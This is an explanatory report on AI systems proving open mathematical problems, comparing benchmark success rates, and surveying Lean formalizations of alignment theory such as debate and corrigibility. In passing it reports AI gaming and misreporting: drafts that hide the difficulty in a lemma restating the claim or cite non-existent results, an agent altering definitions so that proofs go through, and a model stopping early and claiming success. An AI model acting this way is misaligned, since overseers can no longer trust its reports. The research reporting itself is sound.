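The errors add up to at most a constant times 1/log x, which shrinks to zero as x grows, as the conjecture requires. Earlier arguments in effect sent all the water from each number to a single divisor by removing the largest prime factor, so 12 went to 4, then 2, then 1. That choice loses a constant factor, which the new one avoids, as Tao explains in his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*.

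Mathematicians on the forum simplified the proof and found further uses for it. heise online's *Creative solution* reported that Tao saw in it a connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes. Alexeev and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, used the method to prove another conjecture from the same 1966 work (problem 1217) and to give a shorter proof of a theorem by Lichtman (problem 164). A commenter on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858* adapted the idea to that problem, but only after a long exchange with several copies of GPT-5.4 Pro.

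People on the forum also tried to find out how the model had thought of using Λ. Price shared the chat, which included a summary of the model's reasoning. According to the summary, the model had an early idea close to the final proof, searched for counterexamples, and then returned to the first idea, but the summary did not mention Λ. The database therefore has a correct proof and a readable explanation of it, but no record of how the model came to use Λ.

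### What the counts include

The following table shows the number of problems on the site and how many of them had a solution.

| Date | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 27.0% |
| September 2025 | 992 | 352 | 35.5% |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 46.4% |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 47.2% |

The first row comes from *You won't remember all my Erdős problems* (escabeche, 2024), a MetaFilter post, and the third from Quanta Magazine. The other two follow from the figures in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which charts the history of Bloom and Tao's repository.

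Between September 2025 and October 2026, the number of solved problems rose by 224. Willems breaks this down into 177 listed problems whose status changed to solved and 54 that already had a solution when they joined the list, minus six that lost their solved status and one that Bloom and Tao's repository dropped. The number of unsolved problems barely changed, from 640 to 645, because the list also gained about 175 unsolved problems.

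From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, or between five and six a month, compared with roughly 13 a month afterwards. The busiest months of the later period were October 2025 and January 2026, with 28 changes each, while June 2026 had only three. The dates record when someone updated the database, and both monthly rates include solutions that were already years old. Willems' data do not show whether AI contributed to any particular solution.

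The number of solutions in Lean grew from 3 to 313, much faster than the number of solved problems. Even if every problem that was solved or added to the list as solved during the period now had a Lean proof, those problems would account for only 231 of the 313. At least 79 of the new Lean proofs must therefore be for problems that the database already listed as solved in September 2025, so they make existing results more certain without answering new questions.

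### Deciding what matters

A count also gives every problem the same weight. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI systems solved had been obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Mathematicians had forgotten some of them until the website made them popular again. Early in 2026 Tao described a tradeoff between how much of the work an AI system had done and how difficult or novel the solution was. Solutions that AI systems found entirely on their own were mostly short and followed a standard technique, and in many of these cases someone also found an older paper with a very similar result.

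That description soon had exceptions. Adamczewski and Bloom name three problems (90, 146 and 183) that were famous in their fields and that AI systems solved after many papers had made only partial progress. Problem 90 is the unit distance conjecture, the geometry question that an OpenAI model settled in May 2026. In August 2026 Bloom selected the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult, as 68 formal conjectures. By 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI (2026), the research organization that turned his selection into a test.

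Bloom made that selection himself, judging which problems would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Where Erdős had left a problem vague, he chose the question that best captured its spirit. He calls this "a very personal and subjective judgement" and admits a bias towards his own favorite topics. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which all sums of two members are different.

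Someone also has to read the solutions. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system has written and checked and that no human has read or will read. Some experts who could read them are leaving. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI systems solve them. Tao has stepped away from the site's community to get other work done. The open format makes it easy for outsiders to contribute but does not ensure that enough people remain to judge their work.

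In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao warned against using such successes to measure what AI can do. "Successes are announced and failures are not," he said, so nobody knows what share of attempts succeed. People also often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Barreto and Price, for example, sent problems to GPT-5.2 in batches, but the page for a problem they solved does not list the others they tried. They also found the model made little headway when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented problems as easier than they were.

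A Lean proof in the database is evidence that somebody, with some combination of tools, could answer the question by the date of the proof. It doesn't give a success rate, because contributors choose their own problems and mostly report only what worked. Open entries are even harder to interpret, since a reader can't tell whether fifty systems have failed on a problem or nobody has tried it.

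## Tests of AI provers on fixed lists of open problems

Measuring how often AI provers solve open problems requires choosing the problems before the provers start and reporting the failures. Several groups did this between December 2025 and September 2026. The provers' success rates ranged from under 1% to 44%, partly because the provers improved and partly because the groups chose very different problems and counted different things as solutions.

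### Reading 212 proofs by hand

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its model Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in prose, and its built-in language-model verifier discarded those that looked wrong. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers remained after each stage.

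| Stage | Answers | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the verifier | 212 | 30.3% |
| Mathematically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Also answered the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Also seemed to be new | 4 | 0.6% |

The verifier accepted 212 answers. People could give a definite grade to 200 of them, and they found fundamental errors in 137 of those.

Another 50 answers were correct but addressed a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. In a few cases Bloom's site, or Erdős's own paper, had left out a condition. More often a technical term had two legitimate meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one, because nobody had given it the site's conventions. Lean would have accepted all 50 proofs if someone had formalized the same wrong readings.

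Searching the literature took the team longer than checking the proofs. At one stage the team counted nine new solutions, but that number fell to four as its members, outside experts and readers of the published paper found older results. The counterexample for problem 397, for example, answered a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the remaining four would merit a paper by itself. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), mathematicians generally regard the Erdős problems that AI systems solved that winter as easy targets.

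Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051 and disagreed about whether it was correct. The answer justified an important step by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four graders accepted this, but the fifth thought it too loose, and they still disagreed after debating it. A proof assistant would have required the prover to write out the step.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving theorems, because the 13 include old solutions that Aletheia only found and the 700 include problems that were never really open.

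### Letting Lean do the reading

Another Google DeepMind team avoided most of the reading by accepting only Lean proofs. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe its system, AlphaProof Nexus. The user supplies a Lean file with the statement to be proved and a `sorry` where the proof should be, and marks the parts that the system may change. The most elaborate version then works as follows:

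1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafts a proof that may still contain gaps. Lean compiles each draft and returns its error messages, and the model revises.
2. The model can send single gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.
3. Unfinished drafts go into a shared pool. A cheaper model compares them and rates them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system uses the ratings to choose which drafts to develop further.
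4. The search stops when a draft has no gaps left, or after 3,000 rounds.

The ratings are needed because Lean can confirm that a proof is complete but doesn't measure which of two incomplete proofs is closer to working.

The team ran this version on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures library. It resolved nine (2.5%) at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and specialists checked that the nine statements matched the original questions.

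One of the nine was problem 125. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The problem is whether the sums a + b, with a in A and b in B, have positive lower density. Every number up to 61 is such a sum, but 62 and 63 are not, because the largest member of A below 81 is 40 and the largest member of B below 64 is 21, which add up to 61.

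Gaps like this appear wherever a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4. If both are near some number N, the members of A below N reach only about N/2 and those of B only about N/3, so there are no sums between about 5N/6 and N. AlphaProof Nexus's proof uses these near-coincidences to thin out the set of sums repeatedly, until the share of numbers that are sums comes arbitrarily close to zero at some scales. The lower density is therefore zero. The system had first found a proof for exact density, which led people to notice that the problem's wording was ambiguous. It then solved the corrected version.

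The figure of nine out of 353 is a count of statements, and the library often splits a problem into parts or lists variants of it. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements come from seven problems, of which they consider four unambiguously resolved. Problem 12 is still open because the system settled only two of its three parts, and Problem 138 is still open because the system settled only a variant of it. The figure of a few hundred dollars also excludes the money spent on the 344 statements that the system failed to resolve.

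After the main run, the team gave the nine statements to a much simpler agent, with only the language model and Lean in a loop, and it solved all of them. The elaborate agent cost between a half and a fifth as much on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the others. The team did not run the simple agent on the other 344 statements, so it is unknown whether it would have solved some that the elaborate agent missed.

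In many of the best-rated failed drafts, the model moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original claim in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. Other drafts relied on "established results" that did not exist. In a prose proof, a reader might have mistaken either flaw for progress.

### The same 492 conjectures, two to three months later

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested the system on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. It proved 44 conjectures (8.9%) that people then confirmed were correctly stated and previously unproved.

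In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran ordinary language models on the same 492 statements, with a few general tools and a $50 limit per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 statements (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came out two to three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more sophisticated agent made a difference.

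Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, with a spending limit of $200 per conjecture. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points to the share resolved, and the gains had not clearly leveled off at $200.

Each resolved conjecture cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model. These averages appear to leave out failed attempts, since the most expensive solution cost only $47. If every failed attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 had used its full $50, the total would be about $127 per solution, which is still very little.

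These results are the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison between two provers, but the two counts used different rules. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted only proofs whose statements had passed a human review. Adamczewski used the statements as they were, and he thinks it likely that some do not match the original conjectures. Misstated conjectures are usually easier to resolve. When he rechecked the Claude Opus 4.8 proofs with Comparator instead of the tool he had first used, his total fell only from 147 to 144.

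The conjectures may not be very important. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific conjecturer, proposed 37% of them. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

### Problems chosen for their difficulty

The 68 conjectures that Bloom selected from the 652 open problems on his site are at the other extreme. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his rough estimate that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

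Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Epoch AI then ran Astra again on most of the conjectures, with larger budgets and different settings. Counting every attempt, it solved five.

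| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n different whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two subsets have the same sum. For n = 4, the powers of two give {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} has a smaller maximum. Erdős asked whether N must always be at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. The powers of two show that the fraction can't be more than 1/2, and the best previous construction had lowered this to about 0.22. Astra proved that no positive fraction works, though the proof does not establish how large n has to be to get below a given fraction. Bloom reworked the proof in terms of lattices, which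 he found more natural, and he describes the explanations written so far as placeholders until experts can prepare a full paper.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems, compared with roughly $10,000 per solution in the official run. Astra never solved 63 of the conjectures, despite 172 completed attempts at 56 of them. Repeating attempts therefore helped only with a few problems that were just within reach.

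Requiring Lean also makes these scores lower than they would be on a test of mathematical reasoning alone. The OpenAI proof that settled the unit distance conjecture is 18 pages of prose, while its formalization is 1.2 million lines. A prover that found such an argument on a $300 budget would probably never finish formalizing it.

### OpenAI's October release

By 29 October, 17 conjectures on Bloom's list had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that the company published the manuscripts on 6 October, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

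The conjectures on Bloom's list are the easiest part of the release to assess, because people had settled their Lean statements before any solution existed. For other results with a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. For results without a Lean proof, someone has to read the whole argument. It is unclear how many of the 722 manuscripts independent mathematicians have confirmed.

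The First Proof project gives some idea of how much work it takes to referee AI-written proofs. Its organizers collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research without publishing the proofs. In the second round, they ran four AI systems on the problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, thirty referees graded 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. With two referees each, the 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 reports.

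Of the 68 conjectures, 17 (25%) now have solutions, but many of these came from outside the benchmark, which makes a single $300 attempt at each conjecture. The 25% is therefore not comparable with the earlier 3% success rate.

### Theoretical computer science

The theory of computation is the area of mathematics closest to debate, and there is less evidence about AI provers there. Chen and colleagues reported that their system proved about 83% of 248 theorems in theoretical computer science, but people had already proved those theorems. OpenAI announced results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 1 August 2026, but Adamczewski and Bloom count them among the demonstrations that give no success rate.

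Of the open questions that documented AI systems have solved, perhaps the closest to alignment theory is one in optimization. In a min-max problem, one player chooses x to minimize a quantity and an opponent chooses y to maximize it. Both can look for an equilibrium by repeatedly making small changes to their choices. In an "anchored" version, each is also pulled back towards its starting point. The open question was how fast this anchored process converges.

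Tsoukalas and colleagues let AlphaProof Nexus choose the schedule of adjustments as well as write the proof. It found a schedule for which the error after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, improving on the known bound. Debate is also a zero-sum game, but its players exchange arguments under limits on computation, so a result about smoothly adjustable numbers does not directly apply to it.

The same team reports that its successes were concentrated in combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory. Lean's library is mature in these areas, and their problems often break into manageable pieces.

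### Why the rates differ

The table lists the main results by how people or programs chose the problems.

| Test | List | How chosen | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 Erdős problems | Everything marked open | 4 (0.6%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Erdős statements | Everything already formalized | 9 (2.5%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 OEIS conjectures | By Gemini, from 2,649 | 44 (8.9%) |
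| Adamczewski | The same 492 | As above | 147 (29.9%) |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 Erdős conjectures | By Bloom, for interest and difficulty | 2 (2.9%) |

In the last two rows, the percentage for Adamczewski and Bloom is a tenth of that for Tsoukalas and colleagues, although Adamczewski and Bloom used a larger budget and a newer model. The problems explain the difference. Tsoukalas and colleagues had told Gemini to choose conjectures that were not famous and that suited automated proving, whereas Bloom looked for problems that experts had tried and failed to solve.

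The tests also differ in what they count. The 0.6% excludes solutions that Aletheia found in old papers, and the other tests all count a disproof as a success. Some count whole problems, while others count parts or variants. A failure can mean that the prover found no argument, that it found one but reached its spending limit while formalizing it, or that the statement was wrong. *h1* (2026) lists eight targets from Formal Conjectures that another prover proved, two of them only after their statements were corrected.

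A low success rate can still yield many solutions if the list is long and checking takes little effort. The nine successes out of 353 took little human effort because Lean checked the proofs. Failed attempts used computing time, but people had to examine only the statements that the system had resolved. Feng's team, by contrast, had to deal with 212 answers, or 53 for each one that seemed new.

Alignment theory has a much shorter list. If it had 30 open questions with agreed Lean statements, and a prover had a 3% chance of resolving each, the expected number of solutions would be about one, with a 40% chance of none. At 30%, the expected number would be nine. Running the prover once on every question at $300 each would cost at most $9,000, so the results would depend much less on money than on how many questions people can state and the prover's success rate on them.

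No test answers the second question. As with the OEIS conjectures, few people have worked on most alignment questions, and some may have easy answers that nobody has looked for. But the OEIS conjectures involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, which Lean's library covers thoroughly. A question about debate requires definitions of judges, strategies and limits on computation, and a prover might have to build much of the supporting theory itself.

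A short list of questions could still yield more results than its length suggests. One question can produce several formal statements if people add special cases and weaker variants, as the contributors to Formal Conjectures did, although solving a variant can leave the main question open. A short list also makes it practical to try each question repeatedly. If a prover has a one-in-three chance of solving a question on each attempt, as Astra may have had on problem 548, five independent attempts give it an 87% chance of solving the question at least once.

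## Attempts to put alignment theory into Lean

In 2023 Geoffrey Irving wrote the Lean definitions that one version of debate requires, and a few other people have since tried to formalize parts of alignment theory. Their files all compile, but they differ greatly in how much a reader can learn about alignment from their theorems.

### A debate protocol

Irving (2023) formalized the main theorem of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), which concerns debates in which the judge and both debaters have limited computing power. He announced the work on 27 November in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a post on the Lean community's Zulip forum. The code is in a Google DeepMind repository.

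The Lean version of the protocol has three players, Alice, Bob and Vera. They are trying to find the result of a long random computation that produces one bit at a time. The probability that the next bit is 1 depends on an oracle, a source of answers that the players can query but not look inside, which could represent human judgment. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
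2. If Bob accepts her number, the protocol draws the bit with that probability and goes on to the next step.
3. If Bob rejects it, Vera examines that single step, and her verdict ends the debate.

If Bob never objects, the last bit is the answer. Vera therefore examines at most one step, however long the computation is.

To state the theorem, Irving had to define a computation. In his definition, a program can return a result, draw something at random or query an oracle. The program can access the oracle only through these queries, so Lean can count every one. He also defined his own probability distributions with finitely many outcomes, because Mathlib's more general definition kept requiring tedious proofs that an average exists.

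Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in Lean's package index, lists the differences from the paper. The Lean theorem covers only the correctness of the protocol, measures time only by oracle queries, and leaves out memory use. The paper also assumes that any two oracles with similar probabilities lead to similar probabilities for the final answer. Irving assumes this only when one of the two is the oracle actually in use, which makes his theorem slightly stronger.

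Irving co-authored the original theorem, so he was well placed to check that the formal statement matched it. Eric Wieser, an experienced Lean user, also reviewed the code. But hardly anyone else joined in. Shreyas Srinivas welcomed the announcement and asked about the design, but no one in the thread proposed to formalize anything further. Irving called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step".

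*Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, May 2025) describes a formalization of an algorithm by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that learns to predict an outcome y from an input x. A fixed collection of tests checks whether the predictions can be distinguished from reality. The theorem guarantees a circuit whose predictions no test can distinguish from reality by more than ε, and whose size is at most a constant times |Y| log |Y| / ε², where |Y| is the number of possible outcomes. Halving ε therefore quadruples the limit on circuit size. Irving cautioned that the original theorem also tracks the number of samples the algorithm needs and the number of tests.

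That August he invited Lean users to a conference that UK AISI was holding in London in October, alongside a new £15 million fund for alignment research. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, said they could help by verifying the software that safety depends on and by formalizing mathematical results about safety. The only question in the Zulip thread, again from Srinivas, was why the institute was interested in complexity theory.

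Upkeep is another difficulty. In September 2025, Reservoir listed the debate package as depending on Mathlib 4.8.0, whereas formalizations from 2026 use 4.31.0. Anyone combining the package with newer work would have to update it first.

### A definition of "aligned" that admits the opposite

The shutdown problem described earlier concerns an agent that maximizes its expected score. The usual argument for modeling an agent this way is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It is about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. If an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy four conditions, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The conditions are that the agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), that its preferences do not run in circles (transitivity),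 that they have no sudden jumps (continuity), and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change how it ranks them (independence).

*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) verifies the theorem in Isabelle, another proof assistant. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof that such utilities exist and are essentially unique. Li also claims that the formalization gives AI alignment a rigorous foundation with machine-checked guarantees, but the code for that part of the paper does not support this.

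It begins with a structure, `AlignedAIPreferences`, that lists the conditions an AI system must meet to count as aligned. No theorem is derived from it, so its value depends entirely on whether those conditions are the right ones.

One condition, the safety constraint, requires that for every lottery p with any chance of a catastrophic outcome, there is some lottery q that the AI considers at least as good as p. Li proves earlier in the paper that every lottery is at least as good as itself, so q can be p. Every AI system therefore meets the condition, including one that wants a catastrophe above all else. Requiring q to be strictly better would only ensure that no catastrophe is among the AI's favorite outcomes. The AI could still prefer a gamble that risks a catastrophe to a safe but dull alternative.

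Another condition is supposed to make the AI defer to people. In the prose, Li explains that if people prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r, for every lottery r, then the AI should prefer p to q. The code has p and q the other way round in the first half:

(for every r, if people prefer p to r, then they prefer q to r) → the AI prefers p to q

Suppose people prefer health (q) to illness (p). If they consider illness at least as good as some lottery r, they also consider health at least as good as r. So the first half is true, and the AI must consider illness at least as good as health.

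If people's preferences follow expected utility, an AI with the opposite utilities satisfies every condition in the structure. An AI with the same utilities as people fails at least one, unless people are indifferent between all outcomes. Swapping p and q back would fix the reversal, but an AI that is indifferent between all outcomes would still count as aligned.

The part on learning from human preferences has a more serious fault. Li claims to prove that a reward model, a system that learns utilities from examples of what people prefer, will have rational preferences if its data meet certain conditions. The code instead assumes this claim as an axiom, which covers only completeness and transitivity. Any nonempty dataset meets the requirement that the data cover enough cases.

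The axiom is also false. A reward model in the code consists of utilities and a preference relation. By default, the relation prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, so completeness and transitivity follow without any data. But users can replace the default. Suppose the dataset says only that people prefer a to b, and someone defines a model whose preference relation holds for that pair and no other. The dataset is nonempty and consistent, and the model fits it, so the axiom implies that the relation is complete. Completeness requires a to be at least as good as itself, but the relation doesn't hold between a and itself. From this contradiction, anything can be proved in Lean, including 0 = 1. Theorems that do not use the axiom are unaffected, and Lean's command for listing axioms would reveal any that do.

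Li also describes executable code for extracting utilities from someone's preferences. The function meant to compute the utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. The example preferences, which concern four technology stocks, are also a placeholder, under which every lottery is at least as good as every other. A comment in the file gives the output as 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft, but the command that would produce the output is disabled and would give 0 for both if it ran.

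These faults are all in the definitions that Li added, which a reader could have checked against a simple example without knowing much Lean. They don't affect the 1944 theorem itself, whose statement economists have known for decades.

### A map of the open problems

In 2026 Gunnar Zarncke, who founded the alignment research project aintelope, tried to map the whole field. Two other researchers had complained that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Zarncke made a table with a row for each existing research agenda and a column for each open problem. Each cell lists the agenda's evidence on that problem and marks it as conceptual, theoretical, simulated, practical or empirical.

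He then tried to reduce each of his 11 original problems to a proposition that is either true or false, which he calls a bridge. Writing the bridges led him to split value learning and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction) into two parts each, making 13 problems in total.

| Problem | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Embedded agency | The measured boundary of an agent contains whatever really controls its behavior |
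| Value learning | The evidence identifies stable intended values, not just compliance in training |
| Value referents | It remains clear whose values count when hardware or concepts change |
| Corrigibility | Correction that works now goes on protecting the process of correction under pressure |
| Audit independence | The system has not captured the channel through which people audit it |
| Tiling | A successor system keeps the original's values when its picture of the world changes |
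| Goodhart selection | Competition between systems preserves correction instead of rewarding good scores on proxies |
| Inner alignment | Hidden capabilities are limited, and oversight withstands an adversary |
| Acausal coordination | Measurements of coordination remain valid after the systems can no longer communicate |
| Extrapolated volition | Protecting the process by which people revise their values keeps correction intact |
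| Grounding drift | The concepts that an audit relies on do not silently change their meaning |
| Successor gaming | A successor that passes every check is not merely faking |
| Deployment safety | A certified safety case is enough to show that the system is safe |

The columns for value referents, tiling, acausal coordination and extrapolated volition (acting on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer) had little evidence. Zarncke warned that an empty cell might mean neglect, a problem that no longer matters, different terminology or his own mistake. His own work fills a cell in every column, which he attributed to knowing it best rather than to better coverage.

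He also drew a graph of which bridges depend on which. In the first version, extrapolated volition was an alternative route that bypassed five other problems. By 22 August, after comments from readers, he had revised the graph and no longer treated extrapolated volition as a separate route. Publishing such a graph is useful even if the first version is wrong, because others can correct it.

The Lean code, which Zarncke wrote with Anthropic's model Fable, declares the bridges as axioms. The one for corrigibility states that every system with "correction integrity" preserves its "correction operator". Lean can therefore check what follows from the bridges but not whether any of them is true. The repository also contains twelve derivations based on existing literature on topics including debate and shutdown. Zarncke published commands for compiling the code and listing the axioms behind each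 example.

One of the debate theorems is short enough to show in full:

```lean
theorem debate_truth_separated_from_judge_correction_step :
    DebateSelectsTruthLocal debateSeparationStep ∧
    ¬ JudgeCorrectionChannelPreserved debateSeparationStep := by
  constructor <;> decide
```

Going by the names, this theorem shows that a debate can select the truth while something corrupts the channel through which the judge makes corrections. That would be a substantial result. But the proof consists of `constructor`, which splits the claim into its two halves, and `decide`, which evaluates each half by calculation. Calculation is enough because `debateSeparationStep` is one example with fixed numbers in it, and each half compares some of those numbers. The following has the same form:

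```lean
example : (1 : Int) > 0 ∧ ¬ ((0 : Int) > 0) := by
  constructor <;> decide
```

The proof shows only that 1 is positive and 0 is not, and contains no debater, judge or argument. The kernel would also accept it if the first number were called "truth" and the second "correction", because the names have no meaning in Lean beyond their definitions.

A reader who examined the code made this objection and raised others about two more theorems. The first concerns a claim that combines simple facts with "and", "or" and "not". The value of the debate comes from combining the judge's verdicts on those facts in the same way, so if every verdict is correct, the value matches whether the claim is true. But a judge who can assess every fact could work out the answer without debaters. The second theorem gives an example of a false claim that a mistaken judge accepts. The reader pointed out that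 Zarncke had described this as a general result about certification, when it shows only that one wrong verdict can lead to a wrong outcome. The reader was also suspicious of how often the code used axioms.

Zarncke agreed that the name of the first theorem was misleading, that he should not have presented the single example as a general theorem, and that a judge who can score every fact does not need debate. He had assumed the original 2018 theorem on debate, by Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, rather than rederiving it.

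He made three points in defense. The code also contains a version in which the players make actual moves, with a proof that the defender wins exactly when the claim is true. A single example is enough to refute the statement that debate certifies the truth whatever the judge does. The bridges are axioms because they are hypotheses for others to test, while the debate derivations use no axioms. He asked for better ways to package the bridges and offered to make the reader a collaborator.

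The second defense is logically correct, but it refutes a claim that debate theorists don't make, since their theorems assume a judge who can settle the final question correctly. As for the third, a safer way to write the bridges is to define each as a proposition and make it an explicit assumption of every theorem that needs it. Each such theorem then has the form "if this bridge holds, then …", and a false bridge cannot affect the rest of the library, whereas Li's axiom could.

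The reader still doubted whether the method yields meaningful propositions at all, but thought that true-or-false versions of real alignment problems could be important and attract research. The exchange took a few comments and revealed faults that no automatic check would have detected. The map was useful without Lean because other people could see the problems side by side and dispute the connections.

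### Statements by hand, proofs by machine

A 2026 proposal on Manifund, a website where donors pledge money to projects, would separate the two kinds of work more strictly. The applicant, a mathematician with some experience of Lean, wants to formalize existing mathematics from AI safety. Possible sources include work by the researchers John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy and by the nonprofit LawZero, as well as older results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of those older results is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best.

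For each result, the applicant would write a short article in ordinary mathematical language containing only the definitions, the main statement, and notes on any differences from the source. The applicant would then write the same content by hand in a Lean file, leaving the proofs blank and adding small test lemmas that should hold if the definitions are right. AI systems would supply most of the proofs in separate files, and Comparator would check that they prove the original statements.

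The reason for writing statements by hand is that the applicant had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The method saves the most human work when statements are much shorter than proofs. It would also have caught some of the mistakes in Li's code, because a test lemma stating that an AI with the same utilities as people counts as aligned would have been impossible to prove.

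If time allowed, the applicant would also publish Lean challenges and pay bounties to anyone whose solution passed Comparator. Another optional experiment would test how well people can spot deliberately misleading formal statements. That test would be valuable because the method depends on people noticing bad statements.

The applicant asked for a minimum of $7,000 to fund two months and a maximum of $30,000 to fund six. The project was still collecting pledges on 28 July 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether it received the money. The applicant also conceded that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks people to write proofs.

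### Two results in learning theory

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what AI models can represent and how they learn, is close enough to alignment theory that Irving listed the dynamics of learning among the topics of the 2025 conference. In the autumn of 2026, two groups published learning theory results formalized in Lean. In both projects, people chose the question and checked the statements, and AI systems wrote the code.

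In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) studied how many attention heads a very small transformer needs to compute a given function. Transformers are the networks behind current language models, and an attention head is a component that takes a weighted average over the input. The paper's model has a single layer of heads. It takes n bits as input, adds up the heads' outputs and returns yes if the total exceeds a threshold.

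If a function depends only on how many of its n bits are 1, the exact number of heads it needs is the number of times its output changes as the count of ones goes from 0 to n. For "are most of these three bits 1?" the outputs are no, no, yes, yes, with one change, so one head is enough. For parity ("is the number of ones odd?") they are no, yes, no, yes, with three changes, so three bits need three heads.

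Parity on two bits shows why one head is too few. A head's contribution to the total is a fraction whose top and bottom are both linear in the bits, with the bottom always positive. Multiplying through by the bottom turns the yes-or-no test into a linear one, in which the answer is yes when

a + bx + cy > 0

for some fixed numbers a, b and c. For parity, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must pass the test, so adding their two inequalities gives 2a + b + c > 0. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) must fail it, which gives 2a + b + c ≤ 0. Both cannot be true. With H heads, multiplying through by every bottom gives a polynomial of degree at most H that is positive exactly when the answer is yes. This gives a general lower bound, since a function needs at least as many heads as the lowest degree of any such polynomial. If the function depends only on the number of ones, that degree equals the number of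 changes in the list, by a result from 1994.

GPT-5.6 Sol found these proofs in about 9 hours and 38 minutes, without human help or web access. It then took 22 minutes to write the Lean version and save the results. The model had already found the results in an earlier run, but it had no access to that run during this one.

The researchers reported that specifying the question precisely took considerable effort. They also had to adapt a long prompt, because the model stopped early and claimed success when given only a goal. They asked for a function that needs more heads than the general lower bound suggests. The model's first example used 128 bits, and after further requests it produced one with ten. Afterwards the researchers chose which theorems to keep, had a Lean expert check that the formal statements matched the claims, and reorganized the code.

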